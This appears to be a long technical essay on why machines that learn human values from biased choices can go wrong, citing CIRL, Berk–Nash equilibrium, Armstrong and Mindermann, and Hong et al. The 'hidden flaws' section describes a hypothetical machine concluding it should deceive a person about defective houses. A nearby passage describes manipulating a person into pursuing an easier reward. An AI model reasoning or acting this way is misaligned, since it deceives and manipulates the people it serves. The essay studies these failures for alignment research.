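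The machine's model also predicts that its learning will succeed. A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob guarantees that a Bayesian learner's beliefs converge with probability one. But as Esponda and Pouzo explain, the learner calculates that probability from its own model and prior, so the guarantee doesn't cover a world that the model leaves out.

### Three cases in which the machine picks the evidence

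So far the offers have been fixed in advance, but in an assistance game the machine acts on what it believes, and its actions affect what it sees next. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell gave a talk called "The Off-Switch" in a colloquium series at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) lists it among the talks from weeks on robustness and preference specification. People in the workshops that followed came up with three situations in which cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) would go wrong.

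In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, the machine can interpret each of a person's actions as a move in the best joint strategy for the reward she has in mind. It can do this even when its model of the world correctly predicts that she will act differently.

**Circular preferences.** A person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A when she sees two options at a time, as people sometimes do with gambles. When she sees all three, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The machine decides which options to show her. It considers two hypotheses equally likely: that B is worth 10 to her and C 5, or that C is worth 10 and B 5. A is worth nothing under either, and showing all three costs 1. If the machine assumes that she will take the best option in front of her, its expected payoffs are these:

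| Options shown | If she likes B best | If she likes C best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A and B | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| A and C | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

The machine shows her B and C, she takes B, and it becomes certain that she likes B best. If it had shown her all three options, she would have taken C most often. A machine that allowed for noise in her choices (β = 1) and always showed her all three would move towards "C is best" by about 0.83 nats per round, reaching odds of about 4,000 to 1 after ten rounds. A cost of 1 therefore determines which of these two opposite conclusions the machine reaches about her.

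The machine could have discovered that neither hypothesis fits by showing her A and B. She would have taken A, which both hypotheses rule out. But at the start that pair looked worse than the one the machine is showing, and once the machine is certain about B, the two pairs look equally good, so it has no reason to switch.

A person wants to solve a hard puzzle but needs a hint. The machine could solve the puzzle itself, and it may even know that she can't solve it alone. But the game requires it to interpret her behaviour as optimal play, so it has to treat her as capable. When she gives up, the machine must conclude that she doesn't want the puzzle solved.

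Giving a hint would test this, but the machine never gives one if doing so has any downside, however small. It assumes that she can find the solution alone if she wants it, so it treats a hint as useless whether she wants the solution or not. It therefore withholds the hint whatever it believes about her wishes, and she keeps giving up.

**Hidden flaws.** The machine builds houses, and the person approves each one or has it torn down. It can build honestly, in which case 80% of the houses have no flaws, or it can hide any flaws so well that she never finds them. Any house she has torn down is worth nothing. An honestly built house that she approves is worth 10. A house built to deceive her that she approves is worth −100 if she minds deception and 11 if she thinks deception is wonderful, and the machine doesn't know which view she holds.

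In the original analysis of this case, the machine builds the deceptive house. The payoffs support this only under some conditions. If she tears down flawed houses, building honestly is worth 8 on average. The machine expects 11 from deceiving someone who likes being deceived, and 0 from deceiving someone who minds, because it assumes that she would know and tear the house down. At even odds, deception averages 5.5, so a machine with only one house to build would build it honestly.

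With three houses to build, deception becomes the better plan. Building all three honestly is worth 24. The machine could instead deceive her on the first house to see how she reacts. If she approves, it expects 33, since it can deceive her on the other two as well. If she tears the house down, it expects 16, since it can build the other two honestly. The average is 24.5. The real person can't see the flaws, so she approves. The machine reasons that someone who minded would have rejected the house to avoid losing 100, and becomes certain that she likes being deceived. It counts a gain of 33 from the three houses, but the result is −300 if she does mind.

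Allowing for noisy choices wouldn't help here, because the machine's false assumption is that the person knows about the deception. With β = 1, someone who knew about it and minded would approve with a probability of about e^−100, so a single approval still makes the machine nearly certain that she doesn't mind.

*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* makes a more general argument about manipulation. Suppose the machine can trick, drug or propagandise the person so that she pursues a different reward. The machine could treat her new behaviour as irrational, but only if it could already identify which of its own actions are manipulative, and then there would have been no problem. Or it could suppose that she always wanted one thing if manipulated and another if not. Formally it is then only learning her reward, but in practice it chooses which reward she will pursue, and it may choose the one that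 is easier to satisfy.

A commenter on that essay thought these failings were minor, because a machine can hardly work out what someone wants if she can't work it out herself. That reply is somewhat persuasive for the circular preferences, where there may be no settled answer to find. It is much less persuasive for the other two cases, because the person with the puzzle knows she wants it solved, and the person with the house may know she objects to deception.

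### How slight a bias has to be

The workshop participants thought that a machine would still move towards the correct reward despite ordinary noise and slight bias. In the staples example, this holds for noise, provided that the machine assumes the right β or balances its offers. Whether slight bias is harmless depends on how finely the machine distinguishes between values.

We again compare the two hypotheses θ = 10 and θ = 11, with every offer at 10.5 staples and a true rate of 10, and vary the bias.

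| Bias (b) | Offers accepted | Drift towards θ = 11, per offer | Where the belief ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | −0.122 nats | 10 |
| 0.4 | 47.5% | −0.025 nats | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | It never settles |
| 0.6 | 52.5% | 0.025 nats | 11 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 0.122 nats | 11 |

A bias of 0.4 staples is harmless in the long run, but a bias of 0.6 makes the machine certain of the false value. The person behaves almost identically either way, accepting 475 or 525 offers in a thousand. The machine will need several thousand offers before the drift reliably outweighs chance, but by ten thousand it will almost always be certain of one value or the other.

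At exactly half a staple, the two hypotheses fit equally well. Each acceptance adds half a nat to the log odds and each refusal subtracts the same amount, so the log odds follow a random walk with no drift. Such a walk usually moves far from its starting point, so after ten thousand offers the machine will be more than 99% sure of one value or the other about 93% of the time. Berk gave an example of this kind, which Esponda and Pouzo retell with a fair coin and a learner who allows only for a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. The learner swings forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

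When the offers lie midway between two hypotheses, the largest harmless bias is half the distance between them. If the rates are a tenth of a staple apart, the limit is a twentieth. If the machine considers every possible rate, any bias does harm, and the estimate is off by exactly the bias, b. A slight bias then causes only a slight error, so the participants' claim is roughly right if it means that the machine gets close to the truth, but wrong if it means that the machine ends up believing it.

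### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

In the puzzle case, the machine's belief led it to withhold the hint, and her failure without the hint supported the belief. Economists have studied similar loops since the 1970s. One of their ideas, self-confirming equilibrium, describes people whose beliefs match everything they observe but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Such people could still have a correct model of their situation, but they never see the part they are wrong about.

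Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended this to people whose models exclude the truth. The name combines Berk's theorem with John Nash's idea of an equilibrium, in which nobody expects to gain by acting differently. For a single learner, a Berk–Nash equilibrium has two conditions:

- Every action the learner takes is the best one, given its belief.
- The belief gives probability only to the hypotheses that fit best, meaning those with the smallest KL divergence from the data that these actions generate, averaged over how often the learner takes each.

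The second condition makes the best-fitting hypothesis depend on what the learner does. Their main result is that if behaviour settles, it settles at such an equilibrium.

The loop makes no difference for the person with a bias of one staple, because θ = 11 fits best whatever rate the machine offers, but it does matter when the machine assumes the wrong noise level. For example, the unbiased person has a true rate of 10 and a true β of 1, but the machine might assume β = 0.25. Suppose it also considers every rate and always makes the offer that it estimates will leave her two staples better off.

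As the earlier calculation showed, this machine settles on a rate of 11.5 when the offer is held at 9.5 staples. That estimate now leads it to offer 9.5 again, so neither the estimate nor the offer changes. If its estimate were higher, it would ask for more staples, she would accept less often than it predicted, and the estimate would fall. If its estimate were lower, she would accept more often than it predicted, and the estimate would rise. The machine therefore settles at 11.5 wherever it starts. Each trade is meant to give her two staples' worth but gives her only half a staple's worth.

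Offers balanced around her true rate would correct the error, but this machine has no reason to make them. Esponda and Pouzo prove that even a learner who cares about the future, and would give up immediate reward to experiment, can settle on the same wrong beliefs. If the hypotheses that fit best all agree about what the learner is observing, it expects no further observation to change its mind, so it sees no value in experimenting.

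Their 2026 chapter also covers a human learner whose error is overconfidence. A worker's output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise, where the return is how much each unit of effort yields. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that her ability is 1 but she is sure it is 2, the true return is 1, and effort e lowers her payoff by e²/2. Her best effort equals the return, so she should choose 1.

She starts there, expects an output of 3 and gets 2 on average. She never questions her ability, so she concludes that the return must be two-thirds and cuts her effort to match. Her supposed extra ability is now a larger share of what she expects to produce, so the return looks lower still. She ends up with an effort of about 0.62 and a belief that the return is 0.62, which her results confirm. The worker attributes the effect of her overconfidence to a low return, much as the machine attributes the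 effect of the person's bias to the value of paperclips, because each treats only that one number as uncertain.

### When beliefs settle

If the questions are fixed, beliefs settle whenever one hypothesis fits better than all the others, but they may swing forever if two hypotheses tie for best fit. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, identified another way beliefs can fail to settle, which arises when the learner chooses its own questions. Esponda and Pouzo work through a numerical version.

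A monopolist can charge 2 or 10. On average he sells 34 units at the low price and 2 units at the high one, so he earns 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. He believes that sales fall along a straight line as the price rises. The line that fits both averages starts at 42 units at a price of zero and falls by 4 for each unit of price, but he considers only lines that start between 33 and 40 and fall by between 3 and 3.5.

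Suppose he always charges 2 and sells 34 units. The only line he allows that fits those sales starts at 40 and falls by 3 for each unit of price. It predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, which would earn 100, so he raises the price. Now suppose he always charges 10 and sells 2 units. The lines that fit those sales predict between about 27 and 30 sales at a price of 2, which would earn at least 53, so he lowers it again. He never stops switching, because the sales he sees at each price lead him to believe the other would earn more.

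The share of the time in which he charges the high price converges to 1 in 36. At that share, the best-fitting line puts demand at 40 when the price is zero and lowers it by 3⅓ for each unit increase in price, which implies that both prices earn the same. His beliefs about demand therefore converge, but he keeps switching prices because a small surprise in either direction changes which one he thinks is better. His false belief costs him about 2% of his revenue.

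For beliefs and actions to settle together, the equilibrium has to be strict. Esponda and Pouzo report a result by Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack for learners with a finite number of actions. A learner who starts near an equilibrium is very likely to stay there if its action is the only best one under every belief that best fits the resulting data. Otherwise, it may drift away. By this test, the puzzle case is a stable trap, because withholding a hint that would lower the payoff is the only best action whatever the machine believes. The hidden-flaws case is also a stable trap, because a machine that is sure she likes deception expects 11 from deception and only 8 from honesty. The circular-preferences case is less stable. Once the machine is certain about B, showing A with B is equally good, so a machine that broke ties at random would soon see her make a choice it had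 thought impossible.

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that beliefs and actions converge in a class of models where the learner's actions vary continuously and a single number summarizes the learner's beliefs.

Convergence isn't reassuring if the learner gathers less evidence as it becomes more certain. In an example from Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii, which Esponda and Pouzo retell, someone buys information about her own ability until she is sure of it. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that her ability could be 0.2 or 0.6 and is actually 0.2. The probability of good news is 0.11 plus her effort times her ability, but she thinks the constant is 0.10.

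At full effort, good news arrives 31% of the time. She expects 30% if her ability is 0.2 and 70% if it is 0.6, so the evidence strongly favours 0.2, the true value. As she becomes surer of 0.2, she reduces her effort. When her effort has fallen to 0.025, good news arrives 11.5% of the time. At that effort she expects 10.5% if her ability is 0.2 and 11.5% if it is 0.6, so the evidence now favours the wrong value. She also reduces her effort if she becomes nearly sure of 0.6, but then the evidence supports her belief. Frick and colleagues show that in this example beliefs converge to the highest ability on the list, whatever the truth is and however small the original error.

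## Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

The machine in the staples example becomes certain of a false value because its choice model has no term for bias. A designer could add one and have the machine try to learn both v and b. Its hypotheses would then include the truth about this person, v = 10 and b = 1, but the machine could never identify it from her choices alone.

### Two unknowns and one sum

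With the extra term, the chance that she accepts an offer depends on β(v + b − p). Her responses to offers at different rates still reveal β, and they also reveal v + b, the rate at which she accepts half the time (11 staples). But a person with v = 10 and b = 1 accepts every offer with the same probability as a person with v = 11 and b = 0, or v = 14 and b = −3. No number of offers can distinguish these people, so v is not identifiable in the statistical sense.

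The machine's final belief about v therefore depends on its prior. Suppose it starts out expecting a paperclip to be worth about 8 staples to her, with a standard deviation of 3, and expecting no bias on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In the usual notation, which gives the mean and then the variance, v ~ N(8, 9) and b ~ N(0, 1). The machine expects v + b to be 8 and learns that it is 11. It divides the three extra staples between v and b in proportion to their variances:

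mean of v = 8 + (9/10) × 3 = 10.7

mean of b = 0 + (1/10) × 3 = 0.3

The remaining variance of v is (9 × 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.95. If the machine already knows β, the standard deviation falls to about 0.97 after a hundred offers at 10.5 staples and 0.95 after a thousand, and it never falls further.

This machine does better than one that ignores bias. Its 95% range for v, from about 8.8 to 12.6 staples, always includes the true value. If she refuses a paperclip at 10.5 staples, it gives a 58% probability that she has made a mistake, compared with the original machine's 99.999%. But its average estimate is still too high, and more offers of this kind cannot correct it.

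The next table shows what happens with other priors for b. The prior for v and the unlimited record of choices are the same in every row.

| Prior mean of b | Prior standard deviation of b | Final mean of v | Final standard deviation of v | Probability that a trade at 10.5 is good for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (no bias possible) | 11 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 0.49 | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 10.7 | 0.95 | 58% |
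| 0 | 3 | 9.5 | 2.12 | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 9.8 | 0.95 | 23% |
| −1 | 1 | 11.6 | 0.95 | 88% |

The machine will calculate that the trade is probably bad if its designer assumes people lean towards yes, and probably good if the designer assumes they lean towards no. Observing more people wouldn't show which assumption is right. If v + b averages 11 across a thousand people, they might value paperclips at 11 staples on average with no bias, or at 10 with a shared bias of one.

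*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a similar result for choices between two options. In its model, the log odds of choosing one option over the other equal the real difference in value, multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default. The default covers influences such as habit and the order of the options, so it plays the same role as b. Any values and any levels of attention can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly, given the right defaults. If the default is a steady liking for some feature, such as a familiar format, the standard model can fit perfectly while counting that liking as part of the value. This case is harder than the staples one because attention can vary between comparisons, so the data don't identify β either.

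Other evidence, such as response times, can solve part of this problem. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how big the difference was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the easiest pairs. A machine could use response times to find the offers that the staples person finds difficult. But if her bias affects her while she is weighing an offer, she may well hesitate longest at 11 staples, and the machine would again learn only v + b.

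### Planners and rewards

The problem becomes much worse if the machine doesn't know what form a person's errors take. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, so it includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her policy is what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy.

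Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy and how the environment works, so further watching would add nothing. They then prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy.

Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning had found less troublesome ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which behaviour is best. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But the ambiguity between planner and reward can remain no matter how many environments the observer sees.

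Suppose the staples person makes no random errors. She accepts every offer below 11 staples and refuses every offer above 11. At least four explanations fit all her choices.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | Should the machine buy her a paperclip for 10.5 staples? | For 20 staples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly biased | A paperclip is worth 10 staples to her | She treats each offer as one staple better than it is | No | No |
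| Fully rational | A paperclip is worth 11 staples to her | She takes the better option | Yes | No |
| Fully anti-rational | She wants to be rid of both, and a paperclip is 11 times as bad as a staple | She takes the worse option | No | Yes |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She follows a fixed habit | It makes no difference | It makes no difference |

The anti-rational explanation predicts her behaviour perfectly, though it sounds absurd. On this explanation, she dislikes both staples and paperclips, and giving away 20 staples would be worth taking one more paperclip. She refuses the trade only because she always chooses what is worse for her.

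A machine with no assumptions about the planner can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose the machine must choose once between two options, and the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Choosing either option outright risks losing 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no other rule guarantees a smaller expected loss.

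Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. The policy only describes what she does, so calling some of it a mistake requires a standard from outside the policy.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. In the staples example this gives the wrong answer, because "a paperclip is worth 11 staples" needs only one number, while "a paperclip is worth 10 staples and she leans towards yes by one" needs two.

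Armstrong and Mindermann show that the general case is no better. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both, known as their Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument starts from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. A few extra instructions apply its planner to its reward function and produce the policy. A few more turn the policy into any of three degenerate pairs:

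- For the indifferent pair, they set the reward to zero everywhere and use a planner that always produces the policy.
- For the rational pair, they give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and use a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
- For the anti-rational pair, they reverse the signs of both parts of the rational pair.

Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. Reversing signs also works on the reasonable pair, the one that matches our judgements about what the person wants and where she goes wrong. This produces a pair of almost the same length with the opposite reward function, so we can't use simplicity to tell what she wants from what she most wants to avoid.

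These results hold if the programming language can express the extra instructions briefly, as ordinary languages can. They would fail in a language designed so that the reasonable pair has the one-character program "0" and all the other pairs need enormous programs. Few people would accept that language as reasonable, but researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proving it, that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. One of their reasons is that a full account of human error would need many numbers. It would have to include, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant figure affects the price someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and within them, and that the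 same person may change her mind after hearing an argument. Someone who knew the entire policy would still have to settle all these questions to arrive at one reasonable pair. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favors degenerate pairs over the reasonable one. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its program, so a reasonable pair only 100 bits longer than a degenerate one would start out about 10^30 times less probable. If the conjecture is wrong, the reasonable pair is about as simple as pairs in which the person wants nothing or wants the reverse, so a preference for simplicity still doesn't select it.

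Counting running time as well as program length doesn't fix the approach, according to an appendix to the paper. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't fix it either, because a degenerate solution could use the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the rational pair in the other half.

### How strong an assumption is needed

One objection is that the theorems show only that the machine needs some assumption about how people err, not that a good one is hard to find. That reading is correct, and Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept it. They write that their result is "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will suffice.

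Weak assumptions rule out the strangest explanations. If the machine assumes that the person usually takes the better option when a lot is at stake, it can reject the explanations that she is anti-rational or indifferent. If it also assumes that her bias is at most one staple in either direction, v must lie between 10 and 12. A machine that then treats v as 11 loses at most one staple's worth on any offer, which is far from the theorem's worst case. But v could still be 10 or 11, so the machine can't determine whether a trade at 10.5 staples is good for her.

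A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong's informal account of the theorem, proposed assuming that people learn. For example, a child repeatedly chooses between a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, she eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time she reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. An observer who assumes only that she gets better at choosing can conclude that she prefers the cupcake.

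*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies this idea formally for a learner whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. It finds that an observer can generally infer only which action the learner prefers in each situation. That would be enough for the staples example, since such a learner would end up accepting offers below 10 staples and refusing those above. But a person with a lasting bias never becomes that kind of learner, so the assumption fails in the case that causes the problem.

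Another commenter doubted that the framework applies to everything that behaves. A retractable pen leaves marks or doesn't, depending on whether its button has been pressed, and it would be odd to ask what the pen values. The commenter suggested speaking of a reward function when an agent predicts the results of its actions and chooses the best. An observer who sees only behaviour can't check whether an agent works this way inside.

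Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which seeing how a person reasons would help separate her values from her errors. Alice has a strong poker hand, and Bob has been betting as if his is stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think she probably will, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. The two reward functions are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence. Even then, we would have to assume that the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no labelled variables.

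### What people agree to call a mistake

People constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building them into machines openly.

In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong describes three cases in which a single detail changes how much people will pay for chocolates. In the first, experimenters ask people whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then ask what they would really pay. People with higher digits offer more. Almost everyone calls this a bias, and nobody argues that people simply like paying prices close to numbers they have just heard. In the second, the seller is either polite or very rude. Armstrong hasn't run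 this experiment, but he expects people to pay the rude seller less and to disagree about whether that is a bias. In the third, the chocolates are either delicious or disgusting, and the difference in price is plainly a preference. A machine that sees only the change in behaviour therefore can't tell which cases are errors.

The staples person might be like the rude seller. She may accept bad trades because she finds it awkward to say no. If she would rather lose half a staple's worth than disappoint someone, accepting at 10.5 staples is the right choice for her, and b measures something she values. The machine's model excludes this possibility by setting the reward for refusing at zero. Economists often fix the reward of one action so they can calculate the others. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed reward is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still estimate the other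 rewards wrongly.

Whether her yes was a mistake or a kindness also affects what the machine should do if it puts each offer to her in person. If it trades on her behalf without asking her, she has nobody to disappoint, so it should stop buying at 10 staples in either case. Widespread agreement is therefore useful for clear cases such as the social security numbers, but it gives less guidance on biases that are mixed up with manners, loyalty or habit.

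### Errors as the main problem

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. Suppose we had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and had to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, and he considers it wide open.

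Christiano first considers why anyone would infer values. If we only want a machine to perform as well as an expert, it can copy the expert. A perfect copy of the person in the staples example would accept 62% of offers at 10.5 staples, as she does. To do better than her, the machine has to identify which of her choices to discard, and that requires a model of her errors. Christiano therefore regards that model as "the main affair" rather than a refinement.

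The usual way of training models can't produce a model of a person's errors. Engineers improve a predictive model by comparing its predictions with what happens, but the explanations with v = 10 and v = 11 predict her choices equally well. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from their goals would be any easier than describing all of human behaviour. He also thinks that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of how people depart from their goals wasn't well defined than to answer it.

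He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is about right. The route recommendations that Google researchers built from Maps trips suggest that he is right about driving. He doesn't expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company. His argument answers the objection better than the theorems do, because it gives reasons to think that a good assumption is hard to find. But it is a judgement about how difficult the research will be, and a method that worked on broader tasks would count against it.

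### Biases that leave a trace

Some biases are easier to learn than b because they produce patterns that no ordinary preference would. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2016) uses Bayesian inference to identify specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, while inferring the person's preferences.

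Someone who discounts hyperbolically values a reward at its size divided by (1 + k × delay), where k measures her impatience. Suppose k is 0.5 per day. Offered 10 paperclips today or 12 tomorrow, she values the later ones at 12/1.5 = 8 and takes the 10. Offered 10 in thirty days or 12 in thirty-one, she values them at 0.63 and 0.73 and chooses the 12. A person who discounted every day of delay by the same percentage would make the same choice both times. The machine can therefore infer from her reversal that she does not discount this way, and it could learn k from her choices at several delays.

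But the machine has to know which biases to look for and decide what they imply about her values. Interviewed in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. He asks whether this is a bias or "your value of living for the moment". Fitting k wouldn't settle that, because the machine would still need a reason to prefer what she wanted earlier to what she wants now.

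Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show how much the form of the bias matters. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that either pay off or don't, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose an option pays off half the time, but the user mistakes a fifth of its failures for successes. She sees a success rate of 60% and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really pays off 60% of the time. In simulations, no method of telling the two users apart did better than chance. The observer here can confuse a bias with the environment, rather than with a value as in the staples example.

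Confirmation bias differs because it grows with the user's confidence: the surer she is that an option is good, the more of its failures she discounts. If the observer can make a user's favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user abandons it while a biased one keeps choosing it. In one simulated setting, sixteen forced failures in a row let an observer classify about 95% of users correctly, assuming both types were equally common. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that real users would lose patience long before that, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes. They also show that the test can be useless against a fixed bias. The staples person's b is fixed in this sense, since it stays at one staple whatever she believes and whatever has happened before.

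### Learning the bias where the value is known

If the machine can't learn v and b together, it may be able to learn b in a situation where it already knows v. Rohin Shah and colleagues studied this approach in 2019, using tasks with known rewards to learn how people plan and err. In the staples example, an experimenter could promise to redeem every paperclip for exactly ten staples. If the person has no other use for paperclips, v must be 10. When she accepts 62% of offers at 10.5 staples, the machine can work out that b is 1. It can then subtract b from the v + b of 11 in her everyday trades and conclude that a paperclip is worth 10 staples to her there too.

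Economists have used known rewards in a similar way to learn people's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how the players thought the direction of their serves affected their chances of winning.

Both examples rely on two assumptions that can't be confirmed from choices. The first is that the reward is known. A tennis player might also enjoy an impressive serve, and the person in the staples example might want to please the experimenter. The second is that the bias is the same in both tasks. If redeemable paperclips make her more careful, so that her bias in the experiment is only 0.4 staples, the machine will subtract too little and estimate her everyday value at 10.6. It would then mistakenly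 approve the trade at 10.5 staples, based on the bias it measured in the experiment.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an earlier version of Shah and colleagues' paper, then under anonymous review, and call it a promising first try. Its method also assumes that people are close to noisily rational. The planner starts noisily rational and then adapts to fit the behaviour of someone who errs systematically. Starting near rationality steers the machine away from the anti-rational and indifferent explanations. For the staples person, however, the noisily rational planner with v = 11 already predicts every choice perfectly, so her everyday trades would not cause it to adapt.

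## How far off the learned values are: theorems and experiments

In the staples example, the person's bias is one staple and the machine's estimate is one staple too high. If small errors in the choice model always led to small errors in the learned value, designers could start with a crude model of human error and improve it over time. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove whether this holds in general, and they reached different conclusions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are mostly hopeful. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward. Their theorems are compatible because the two groups measure error differently and let the machine consider different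 reward functions.

### When a small error stays small

Hong and colleagues measure how wrong a choice model is by the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the choices the model predicts for someone with her true values. Their main result limits the squared error in the machine's estimate, averaged over the data it might see:

expected (estimate − true value)² ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

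The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of a choice's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards by at least c everywhere, both in the machine's model and in the person's real behaviour. In the staples example with β = 1, the bend equals the probability of accepting times the probability of refusing. It is 0.25 when she is equally likely to accept or refuse, and close to zero when her answer is almost certain.

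To check the theorem with the staples person, suppose her true rate is 10 staples, every offer is at 10.5, and the machine considers all rates between 9 and 12.

| Bias (b) | Divergence, in nats | c | Largest error the theorem allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.140 | 0.13 staples | 0.1 staples |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.105 | 0.77 staples | 0.5 staples |
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.070 | 1.87 staples | 1 staple |

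The limit is less than twice the actual error in every row, so the theorem is informative here. But the limit depends heavily on which rates the machine considers. For a range of 5 to 15 staples, c falls to 0.004 and the limit for a bias of one staple rises to 7.8 staples, which is useless because no estimate in that range can be more than 5 staples from the truth. If the machine considers every possible rate, c is zero and the theorem doesn't apply, although the actual error is still one staple.

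The theorem also limits the squared error, so dividing the divergence by 100 divides the limit on the error by only 10.

Strong log-concavity can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone in the middle of a three-by-three grid whose best move is up if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. When she moves up, the machine learns that θ is probably low or high, so the curve has two peaks and can't bend downwards everywhere. In their experiments, they found that many natural biases satisfied the assumption. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues never establish whether it should hold in typical cases.

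Hong and colleagues also work out what the theorem implies for short-sighted people. Researchers usually represent patience by a discount factor γ, so that a reward one step later is worth γ times as much as the same reward now. If the machine assumes one factor and the person has another, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference between the factors) / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor)).

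The limit shrinks in proportion to the error, which is encouraging, but it can still be very large. One of the test problems has five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the other discount factor is 0.97, the limit on the divergence is 500 nats. The staples machine became certain of a false value at 0.122 nats per offer, so a limit of 500 gives a designer no practical assurance. Experiments are needed to find out whether the divergence is smaller in practice.

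### When a small error becomes a large one

The same paper has a negative result for problems with continuous actions, such as how far to push a joystick. For any data the machine might see and any choice model it might assume, there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values the machine gets badly wrong. Those data are also what that person would be most likely to produce, so the error isn't due to an unlucky sample.

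The proof gives this person a strong attraction only to the exact actions that the machine observed. In one example, actions range from 0 to 1. A person with θ near 0 mostly benefits from low actions but greatly overrates a tiny band of actions around 1. The band is so narrow that it hardly changes her overall behaviour. If the machine observes her choosing 1, however, it infers that θ is near 1, which is nearly the largest possible error.

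Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since a real person's quirks would have to coincide with the data. It also can't happen to the staples person, because she has only two possible answers, so a bias can't be confined to a narrow band of actions.

Skalse and Abate's negative result also holds for less strange people, because it covers every continuous choice model, meaning one in which a tiny change in the rewards makes only a tiny change in behaviour. With β = 1, the staples person accepts a trade 50.25% of the time if it gains her a hundredth of a staple, and 49.75% of the time if it loses her that much. An error in the model that shifts her acceptance rate by half a percentage point can therefore make the machine conclude that she wants a trade she would rather refuse.

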